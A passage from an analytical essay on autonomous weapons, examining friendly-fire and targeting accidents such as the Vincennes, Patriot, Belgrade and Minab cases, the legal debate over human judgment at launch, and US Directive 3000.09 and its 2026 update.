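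Hawley is therefore less hopeful than the Defense Science Board about giving operators more control. He doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that does nothing unusual for days and then requires a decision within seconds, and he argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. The two views are compatible if "more control" means expert crews and more ways to intervene, but not if it only means another person watching the same screen, since operators were already watching when a Patriot shot down the Tornado.

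### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew concluded that the airliner was an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain ordered two missiles fired at it, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether Aegis or its crew misread the aircraft. In their study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues state that Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's reports. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily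 along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian IFF code, but crew members had reported a descent and a code associated with Iranian F-14s.

So the crew were wrong even though their data were right, although "identified" probably overstates what Aegis did. It measured the aircraft's height and received its code, and the crew had to conclude from these that it was an airliner. Fogarty thought that stress and an expectation of attack had led the crew to distort what they saw without realising it. They had reasons to expect an attack. Kahn and colleagues mention warnings about that particular weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

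The design made the mistake easier to make because the large displays in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's review recommended looking into a way to show this. The choice of location also mattered, because the ship was fighting under a civilian air route, where most aircraft would be harmless. But the final error was a human decision to fire, made in a few minutes during a battle.

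Aegis would not necessarily have done better in automatic mode. Its crew write the rules it follows, and a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas would also have destroyed the airliner. A rule to fire only if the aircraft was descending rapidly might have spared it. The result would have depended on what the officers had anticipated when they wrote the rules weeks beforehand, with time to look up airline schedules.

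Automation bias can't explain the Aegis accident, since the crew would have done better to believe the computer's data. A general instruction to trust the machine more would have prevented that accident but made the Patriot accidents more likely, because those crews needed to doubt their data. An instruction to trust it less would have had the opposite effect.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

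Kahn and colleagues chose Patriot and Aegis because the two systems can do much the same things. Both can identify aircraft automatically, recommend targets and fire without human approval, but the services used them very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave very little time to respond. Training consisted largely of drills. Two people in a van ran each battery's engagements, and Hawley says the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work together to identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Navy training emphasises that the equipment can fail and that the sailors are responsible for the result.

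The Navy's approach looks better, and the Army seems to have agreed. After 2003 it tested a new command post for Patriot battalions, which Hawley compares to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, where officers direct a battle. The new post was meant to involve more people, with a wider view of the airspace, in each firing decision. The Army still had to find out whether they could decide fast enough.

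Yet the Navy's scepticism had limits. A 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned that a missing IFF reply might simply mean faulty equipment, and told crews to send aircraft to look. But if time was short and no correct reply came, crews must assume the contact was an enemy. A crew that applied this advice to the Tornado would have had good grounds to fire.

The comparison also can't show how much safer the Navy's approach is, because it rests on a handful of accidents and the two services faced different threats. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which may leave too little time for a careful discussion in a crowded room. Aegis, with people firmly in charge, had killed far more people in 1988 than Patriot did in 2003, mostly because the aircraft it shot down was an airliner.

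A more recent accident showed that Aegis crews can make the same kind of mistake as Patriot crews. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi drones and missiles, when it shot down an American F/A-18 that was coming in to land on the carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both people aboard the jet ejected and survived. A minute or so later the ship fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

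The Navy's investigators blamed the captain and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that the ship's IFF had been failing on and off, that the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working, and that the data link for sharing aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks. Some of the crew missed or ignored calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous forty-five days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training.

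As in the Tornado's case, the IFF signal was missing, the crew had a poor picture of the airspace, and they had practiced too little for the situation. The causes also arose at similar stages. The IFF software fault was a design problem, which the Navy also found on other ships. Keeping the Gettysburg out of the planning was a deployment mistake, made by people who weren't in the room when the captain fired. The decision to fire was entirely human. An officer or a computer with an accurate list of returning jets and a working IFF would probably have made a better one.

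### When the weapon has nothing left to decide

In some accidents, the mistake happens before anyone fires a weapon. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where American aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone. All 26 people on board died. The pilots had flown past to look at the helicopters and mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds. The Black Hawks' large external fuel tanks made them look somewhat like Hinds.

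The official investigation found that the pilots weren't the only ones who made mistakes. The crew of an airborne radar plane had tracked the helicopters earlier but didn't warn the pilots. The helicopters were using a different IFF code from the one the fighters checked for, and they weren't on the pilots' schedule for the day. Both missiles, one of them a self-steering AMRAAM, hit the targets the pilots had chosen. The pilots weren't under attack and could have taken longer, but extra time helps only if people use it to get information they don't already have.

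The mistake that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was made days before the aircraft took off. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the embassy with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. CIA officers had tried to locate the agency from street addresses, using a method unsuited to the purpose, and picked the wrong building. The databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target beforehand, but they didn't stop the strike. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

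The bombs hit the coordinates they were given, but those coordinates were for the wrong building, so better guidance would not have helped. A second check failed to catch the error because it relied on an out-of-date list. A bomb with a camera might have aborted the attack if its software could tell an embassy from an office block, but that seems hard to do.

The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, looks similar so far. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and that commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the compound by 2017.

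In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had breached its duty to take every practicable step to check whether the building was a military target. The mission said that this went beyond negligence, and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. On these findings, the decision that failed was the choice of target, before anyone launched a missile.

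The Pentagon's inquiry could help explain why nobody noticed the school, but in mid-October officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Unnamed officials have told reporters that old intelligence, rushed planning and too much reliance on Maven, the AI-based targeting system, all contributed. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the Minab strike is good evidence of a failure to check a target, but much weaker evidence about AI's role in that failure.

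## Whether judgment at deployment is enough

The bombing of the embassy in Belgrade and the strike on the school in Minab both went wrong before anyone launched a weapon. If people can make such serious mistakes that early, perhaps careful judgment before launch is also all the human judgment that an attack needs. Several writers on autonomous weapons defend some version of this view. It depends on four premises:

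1. The law of armed conflict imposes duties on people, not on weapons.
2. People can carry out those duties when they launch the weapon.
3. If the weapon's behaviour is predictable enough in that setting, its attacks carry out the judgment people made at launch.
4. Nothing outside the law calls for a human decision about each target.

Supporters seldom state the last premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

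These duties come from three rules. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to check their targets and spare civilians.

### Duties that fall on people

In law, an attack is an act of violence, and Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that only an agent can act. On this view, an autonomous weapon merely executes a process, as an artillery shell does once a crew has fired it. If an attack is unlawful, a person broke the law, usually by launching the weapon in the wrong place. In Wood's example, which resembles the notional munition's problem with cranes, an anti-tank weapon may strike civilian construction vehicles. That makes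 it wrong to use the weapon in some areas but doesn't make the weapon itself unlawful.

Wood tests this on a harder case. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The centre is so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker could bomb it, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would kill the soldiers, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians as well.

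One could object that the drone would be targeting civilians, while the bomb would only kill them incidentally. Wood asks in reply who would have broken the law, and when. The drone isn't an agent, and the person who launched it aimed it at a military objective, as a bomber crew would have. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, because it kills fewer civilians.

This conclusion seems right, but it depends heavily on the estimate of three to five being sound. If the drone might also leave the building and shoot people in the street, the bomb could be the better choice. The example also shows that counting mistaken engagements is a poor way to compare weapons on its own. Each cleaner the drone shoots is a mistaken engagement, while the bomb could kill all ten civilians without one, so an army that used only this count would choose the bomb.

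Some who reject a requirement for human control don't rely on the first premise. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts that the law binds planners and commanders, but argues that it requires a particular analysis without requiring a human to perform it. A weapon might one day do the analysis as well as a person. On that view, people don't have to make every judgment before launch, because the weapon could make some of them later.

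### What a commander can judge at launch

The main rules on precautions are in Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. They had previously rested on custom and on broad readings of older treaties, according to Queguiner, until negotiators wrote them into a list. In short, attackers must:

- take constant care to spare civilians during military operations
- do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military
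- choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, when several offer a similar advantage

Several of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Swiss negotiators worried that this wording would burden junior officers, but most delegations wanted one rule that covered everyone from headquarters to close combat. Jensen takes this to mean that the law already allows judgment to be spread across many people, and borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a pilot in bad weather bombs a target that others have chosen and a lawyer has reviewed. The pilot can't see the target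 and relies on the briefing and the aircraft's computer. If that is lawful, the person closest to the attack doesn't have to be the one who judges it.

Most of the listed duties can be carried out before launch, but the duty to cancel an attack is different because the scene may change afterwards. Jensen argues, much as the Dutch advisers did with their catapult example, that this duty applies only until launch because nobody can cancel a missile or shell in flight.

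Yet Jensen also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence from outside or evidence it gathers itself. The two statements are consistent only if launching an autonomous weapon differs from firing a shell. That distinction is reasonable for a weapon that searches, since it stays in the air far longer than a shell. By Jensen's standard, the basic version of the notional munition is unacceptable, because nobody can recall it and it can't detect civilians.

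A soldier may also surrender after the weapon is launched. Wood points out that surrender consists of outward signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, and says that some existing weapons can recognise them. An attacker's legal duties also depend on what the attacker can reasonably know. Infantry clearing a trench must spare a man who is plainly too badly wounded to fight, while a pilot passing overhead at high speed may have no way to tell. Wood applies the same reasoning to weapons with poor sensors. But the commander's choice of weapon determines how much the attacker can see. The duty to choose weapons that minimise harm limits that choice, but only if a weapon with better sensors is available.

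Proportionality is harder to settle at launch. A target profile can describe a launcher, but it can't express how much military advantage destroying it would bring or how many civilian deaths would be excessive. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted by Jensen, notes that the law's terms may be vague on purpose, to leave room for context and expert judgment, but software needs precise labels. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, supports autonomous weapons but accepts that machines will struggle to assess military advantage.

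Supporters reply that the profile doesn't need to express proportionality, because the commander can judge it for the whole search. This works well at sea or in empty desert, where there are hardly any civilians. Elsewhere, the average expected harm over the search area can be acceptable even when one of the possible attacks isn't. Suppose a commander would accept up to five civilian deaths to destroy a launcher, and there are ten launchers in the area. Nine have no civilians nearby, and the tenth is beside a clinic with forty people inside. The munition is equally likely to attack any of them, so the expected number of civilian deaths is four, which is within the limit. But there is a one in ten chance that it kills forty people, in an attack the commander would have refused if asked about that launcher.

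If the planners know about the clinic, they can exclude it from the search area. If they can't know about it, they are in much the same position as an artillery officer firing at the same place. The difficult cases are those in which the planners didn't know about the clinic but a person watching through the munition's camera would have seen it. The munition could have a cruder rule, such as never diving within 200 metres of a person. That would spare the clinic, but it would also spare a launcher with its crew beside it, and it would apply equally whether the launcher was broken or about to fire on a city.

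### How predictable is enough

Wood requires a weapon to be "predictable enough for a particular mission", not fully predictable. A less predictable weapon would be suitable for fewer missions, but someone still has to establish how predictable it is.

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes certifying weapons according to how uncertain the engagement is. She would replace the demand for meaningful human control with two layers of "meaningful human certification". First, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Then the manufacturer and the military have to show that the weapon can identify and engage that kind of target better than people can.

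Her examples are two accidents from the previous section. The strike that hit the embassy in Belgrade should have been a low-uncertainty engagement, since the intended target was a building that planners had days to study. For such targets, she argues, a Tomahawk cruise missile already outperforms a pilot, who is tired, busy and possibly under fire. The shooting down of the Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq was a high-uncertainty engagement, because the targets were moving and unidentified and there was very little time. She would keep people in control in such cases, because image-recognition software was too unreliable. But if a weapon proved better than people at these tasks, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

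The proposal is sensible, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapon. Its weakness is that "low uncertainty" can describe where a building is without describing what it is. The two Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab were flying to a fixed target too. Cummings admits that people make mistakes when they choose targets, but her second layer can't catch them. (She also counts the Tomahawk as partly autonomous, though it is semi-autonomous in the sense used here.)

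Her view of the software dates from 2019. One of her examples is a network that recognised an upright school bus but misidentified it in unusual positions. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, although Shaya's experiments in 2026 found a similar weakness with radar images taken from unfamiliar angles.

It is also hard to prove that a weapon is better than people. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack one harmless vehicle in a hundred. To be 95% confident that the weapon's rate is lower, testers would have to show it about 300 harmless vehicles and see it attack none of them, since a weapon with a 1% error rate would pass that test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the earlier example, the drone needed a rate of one in 2,500 to be as reliable near the town as in the remote box. Proving this would take about 7,500 harmless vehicles, again with no mistakes. The test conditions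 would also have to resemble those in which the army plans to use the weapon, and a new season or type of lorry could make some of the tests irrelevant.

Sometimes a manufacturer doubts that its own product is predictable enough. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, saying they weren't reliable enough. This objection applies only to the third premise. It doesn't imply that the law requires a human to approve each attack, and better models could remove it. It also has little bearing on older autonomous weapons, such as Phalanx, that don't use this kind of AI. But a commander who used a model in a weapon after its maker had called it unreliable could hardly claim that a failure was unforeseeable.

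### Who answers for an unforeseen attack

Even a well-tested weapon will occasionally do something nobody expected. Critics ask who is responsible for an attack nobody could have foreseen at launch, if that is the only point at which people exercise judgment.

Heller accepts that nobody would be criminally responsible in such a case, but points out that the same is true of other accidents in war. If wind carries a bomb from a military base into a village, or a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, nobody has committed a war crime. Heller thinks the important question is whether autonomous weapons will cause such accidents more often than soldiers do.

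That comparison is right for a single weapon, but it leaves out Scharre's point about shared faults. If every munition of one type has the same unforeseeable fault, there could be a hundred attacks in one afternoon for which nobody may be responsible.

Some attacks that look unforeseeable were foreseeable to somebody. In one of Heller's examples, a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of police officers. The officer who activated it didn't know that it couldn't tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who had tested it did. Heller thinks the programmer could be convicted of aiding a war crime. A commander deciding whether to deploy a weapon can judge it only by what other people pass on, and the Patriot crews never learned about the faults that tests had found.

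Criminal law isn't well suited to careless mistakes of this kind. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) considers a drone that reports an enemy military vehicle. The operator approves the attack or decides not to veto it, and the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. For most war crimes, the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge. If automation bias led the operator to trust the machine too much, the operator probably didn't know that the target was civilian, and so isn't guilty. An honest mistake excuses the operator even if it was unreasonable.

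Some courts and national laws set a lower bar. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, or knowingly taking a risk, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But an operator with a strong automation bias may not have noticed any risk. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider making negligence enough, or even imposing liability without fault, perhaps with lighter sentences. Some evidence, though disputed, indicates that holding operators accountable makes them less prone to automation bias.

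A negligence standard would probably suit the deployment decision better than the supervisor's decision. A court can reasonably ask whether a commander with three days to plan read the test report, but it is much harder to say what a reasonable supervisor would have noticed in five seconds. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Michael Santoro, in the Modern War Institute article mentioned earlier, would extend that distinction to everyone involved, including an engineer who ignored a known fault and an official who bought the weapon without proper checks.

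Jensen and Sharp, in their Lieber Institute article, add that commanders who can't switch a weapon off can't be held responsible when it goes wrong, any more than they can for unforeseeable weather. They argue that states should therefore build in a way to intervene. As a rule about blame, though, this would let a commander avoid responsibility by choosing a weapon with no off switch. It seems better to hold the commander responsible for that choice, which, unlike the weather, is under the commander's control.

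### The white van

Wood holds that good judgment at launch can be enough. Santoro, a professor of management, goes further, arguing that a decision made in advance is usually better than one made under fire, so a last-minute human veto is a poor safeguard where the stakes are highest.

Santoro gives the example of a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van and little else is known. Any white van that soldiers or a drone encounter may hold explosives or a family, so they have to rely on clues such as how it moves, the time of day and whether it is near a known threat. Santoro disputes the common claim that only a human on the spot can weigh such clues. He argues that if the clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is acting on intuition while tired and frightened.

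Attacking more vans stops more bombs but also kills more families. Santoro holds that political and military leaders must decide this tradeoff beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on each soldier's nerves.

A small calculation shows what they would have to settle. Let H be the harm of destroying a harmless van and M the harm of missing a hostile one. If p is the probability that the van is hostile, attacking it does less expected harm than letting it go when:

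p > H ÷ (H + M)

If the leaders decide that destroying a harmless van is four times as bad as missing a hostile one, p, the probability that a van is hostile, must be above 0.8 to justify an attack. Suppose that one white van in a hundred is hostile, and that each of three independent clues is ten times as common among hostile vans as among harmless ones. The chance that a van is hostile is then 9% with one clue, 50% with two and 91% with three. The rule is therefore to attack on three clues and hold fire on two, though a frightened soldier might well shoot on two.

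But in a city where only one white van in a thousand is hostile, a van with all three clues has only a 50% chance of being hostile. A weapon that still attacks on three clues will be wrong half the time, even though the leaders' balance hasn't changed. Santoro puts the most important judgment at the design stage, when people set these parameters. Someone still has to check, before each deployment, that the numbers behind the rule fit the place.

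Santoro also considers the objection that combat is too varied for any model to learn. He asks why one person under extreme pressure would handle such a new situation better. This is only partly convincing, because a person who realises that something is strange can hold fire and ask for help. Engineers can program a weapon to do the same, but its scores may not show that conditions have changed.

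His case against the veto also applies only to an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. A scout who can see children through the van's back window has more information, as do people at headquarters who have just heard that a wedding party is travelling in white vans. The experiments described earlier fit this distinction fairly well, since people deferred to the machine most when they had nothing to check it against.

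Santoro would keep operators, but have them watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a sudden change in what it attacks. That could work for a reusable drone, since an operator could notice that it has made thirty attacks in an area when it normally makes about ten. With munitions that attack only once, the operator would see no pattern until several had struck, and could then only stop further launches.

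### A human decision about each person

Some critics would consider judgment at deployment insufficient even if the weapon never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, accepted that a machine might be more accurate than a person, but argued that killing is so grave that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a related argument that people who don't know exactly what a weapon will strike aren't applying their intent to each attack.

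Heller answers the Red Cross by pointing to older weapons and tactics that few people object to on these grounds. A homing torpedo dropped from a helicopter attacks any submarine it finds within range. Soldiers have long fired into an area where they believe the enemy is, without choosing anyone in particular. If killing requires a fresh decision about each person, much of ordinary warfare does not meet that requirement.

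Heller also thinks critics compare machines with soldiers who don't exist. Human Rights Watch imagined a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and argued that a human would recognise that she was afraid and the children were playing. Heller replies that a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a friend die could easily shoot if the children were fifteen and their guns looked real.

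Experience may not do much to reduce bias in judging threats. In one study that Heller describes, naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They ignored base rates and gave too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and the experienced officers were as biased as the trainees. Heller, following Cummings, proposes relying on the people who program and activate weapons in the "cooler moments" before combat, when they have time to think.

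Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of last-second decisions, but it is weaker as a defence of early ones. Heller concedes that planners have biases too, but expects time to reduce them. The officials who chose the wrong building in Belgrade had days to think and were not under fire, but time alone did not correct an out-of-date address.

Heller also sometimes overestimates the machines. Some of Heller's evidence that they recognise objects as well as people do comes from a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with about 95% accuracy. Shaya's network was about as accurate on pictures with familiar backgrounds, but it got most pictures with new backgrounds wrong. But Heller admits that a person would be better placed than a machine to understand the situation if the mother never shouted anything like "toy".

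Accuracy can't settle the disagreement with Heyns, because he cared about more than accuracy. A fresh decision also leaves room for mercy. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that they could shoot him. They decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller largely agrees with the sergeant, and adds that compassion matters little to someone firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away.

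Someone who agrees with Heyns can accept Heller's comparison and conclude that firing blindly into an area is also wrong. That position is consistent, but it would rule out much more than autonomous weapons. Heyns's objection is strongest against weapons that target individual people and weakest against a ship's gun that shoots at missiles, which usually involves no decision about killing a person. The notional munition falls in between because it targets vehicles that have crews.

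### Six hours above a road

Suppose a commander sends the notional munition to search for launchers hidden among farm sheds. A road runs through the search box. Scouts have watched it since the previous evening and seen no civilians, and lawyers have approved the plan. The search is to last six hours, which is realistic, since Jensen cites a figure of up to nine hours for one version of Harpy. In the fourth hour, three hundred refugees from a town attacked that morning walk into the box and stop to rest beside a shed with a launcher inside. When the crew drives the launcher out, the munition gives it a score of 0.93 and dives, killing the crew and forty refugees.

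As in the earlier, shorter refugee example, the munition worked as designed and hit a lawful target, so the commander probably committed no crime. Heller gives a similar example of a soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby. If dozens more arrive while the rocket is in flight, the soldier hasn't committed a war crime. But the rocket flies for minutes at most, and the munition had been searching for more than three hours.

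Article 57 requires people to cancel an attack when it "becomes apparent" that the harm to civilians would be excessive. With the basic munition and no one watching the road, this never becomes apparent to anybody. If the duty to cancel were the only one, a commander could avoid it by not looking. But the commander must also choose a weapon that would minimise harm to civilians and take constant care to spare them. Both duties apply to the decision to send a weapon that nobody can recall, with nobody watching the road.

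So whether the launch was justified depends partly on whether the commander could have expected refugees. People flee along roads when fighting starts, so a commander who knew that an attack on the town was planned for that morning should have expected them, even though nobody could have known they would arrive in the fourth hour. In that case the launch was a mistaken deployment, even though the box was empty at the time. If the box had been a stretch of desert with no road and no town within a day's walk, the same launch might have been justified.

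The commander could have reduced the risk without new technology. Suppose there is a 2% chance in each hour that refugees arrive, and that they stay once they do. If nothing ends the six-hour search early, refugees will be present for an average of about 21 minutes of it, though most such searches would have no overlap and a few would have hours of it. If the commander instead sends a new munition each hour, and only after scouts have confirmed that the box is still empty, the average overlap falls to between three and four minutes. The average overlap grows roughly with the square of the time since anyone last checked. Hourly launches use more munitions, and the army has to keep scouts near the road.

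If the commander has the version with a radio link, a scout who sees the refugees can call headquarters, and an operator can stop the search. That takes human judgment after launch, but no one has to approve each target or override the munition in the last five seconds. The operator may have an hour to act. With the basic version, the scout can make the same call, but the only option is to try to get three hundred people away from the shed before the launcher comes out.

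## What current rules require before and after activation

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict covers both the launch of the notional munition and its effects, but whether anyone can recall the munition if it is flying over refugees depends largely on what the purchasing government asked for. Most of the specific rules are national, and the American ones are among the most detailed any government has published.

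### Directive 3000.09 before activation

Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so it binds the department's own staff, and the department can change or waive it. Most of its requirements apply before activation, and many apply years before a commander is involved.

The US Department of Defense requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intended. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers later change the software, they must check that the change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature.

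Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

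Before development, the officials examine the design, including whether the weapon's method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything else in the area. Before fielding, they want evidence that the training and controls work, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. There must also be a system for detecting changes in where and how forces use the weapon.

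The notional munition would need both approvals. If the officials had approved it for the desert, the army would need new approvals to use it near towns, provided that setting differed "substantially" and fell outside the original approval. This is a good rule, since in the two-stage model, moving the same drone from the remote box to the one near a town raised mistaken attacks from 8% to 82%. But the rule's effect depends on how broadly the officials worded the first approval. If they had approved attacks on "air-defence vehicles on land", the army could use the munition in either place.

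Some weapons don't need these approvals, though they still need testing and a legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they attack only objects and defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones. For bases and crewed ships and vehicles, this exemption covers only defense against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so Phalanx in automatic mode would qualify.

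Exempting such weapons is practical, but it means the department relies on supervision where supervisors have the least time to act. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably also be exempt, and operators were at their consoles during both of Patriot's friendly-fire accidents in 2003.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on such a waiver.

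It covers the deployment decision much more briefly. Anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and training. They need approval to use a weapon outside its exemption. For example, the commander of a base with an exempt anti-drone gun can't set it to attack people without approval.

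The directive sets no numerical limit on the size of a search area or the length of a search, a gap that Deveraux's checklist is meant to fill. It also doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the review before development, however, officials must verify that the design allows such judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes". This suggests judgment during planning counts, and that a person need not judge each target.

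### Directive 3000.09 after activation

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop or use that phrase. When the department issued the current version, Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the update, told reporters that it didn't prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

An active weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended limits must end it or get further operator input. Its controls must show its status clearly and give trained operators a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. Only weapons defined as operator-supervised must let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A developer can leave out that ability but then can't use the exemptions for defensive weapons.

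The directive may require more of weapons that use AI, because it incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If the munition's recognition software counts as AI, this principle seems to require some way of stopping the munition in flight, which the basic version lacks. The principle doesn't specify who must be able to do this, or how fast. The department could argue that the munition complies because it disarms itself when time runs out, or because commanders can withdraw the whole type from service, but neither would protect the driver of a crane that the munition has already mistaken for a launcher.

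Officials still describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. That is true only if "the loop" means something like the Dutch government's "wider loop", which includes the decision to deploy the weapon.

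### The update due in September

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 version is the latest public one.

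The memorandum gives only general guidance on what should change. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster. That policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum uses "controllability" to mean that people can monitor a system's behavior and results and correct it when necessary. Nobody can do this with the basic munition once it is in the air. If the new directive applied this definition to each weapon in flight, it would be stricter than the present one. But the definition could also mean that engineers study the results of past strikes and correct the software before the next ones, which would change very little.

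The memorandum directs the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* trace this provision to the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum doesn't specify whether a weapon's operator should have an off switch.

People who know the directive well disagree about how worried to be. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum and thought it reasonable to update the directive as technology changes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, thought 90 days was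 enough for modest changes but not enough to do a sweeping revision properly. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for a limited update to the definitions.

The department has meanwhile moved quickly to acquire more unmanned weapons. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to start operating by October 2027. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Some of these will not be autonomous in the sense used here, but the department may buy many autonomous ones before it publishes new rules for reviewing them.

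### A targeting doctrine that expects AI to act first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, its official procedures for deciding what to attack. It didn't announce the change, which became public in June through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, a person initiates actions in current systems with a "human in the loop". The chapter predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

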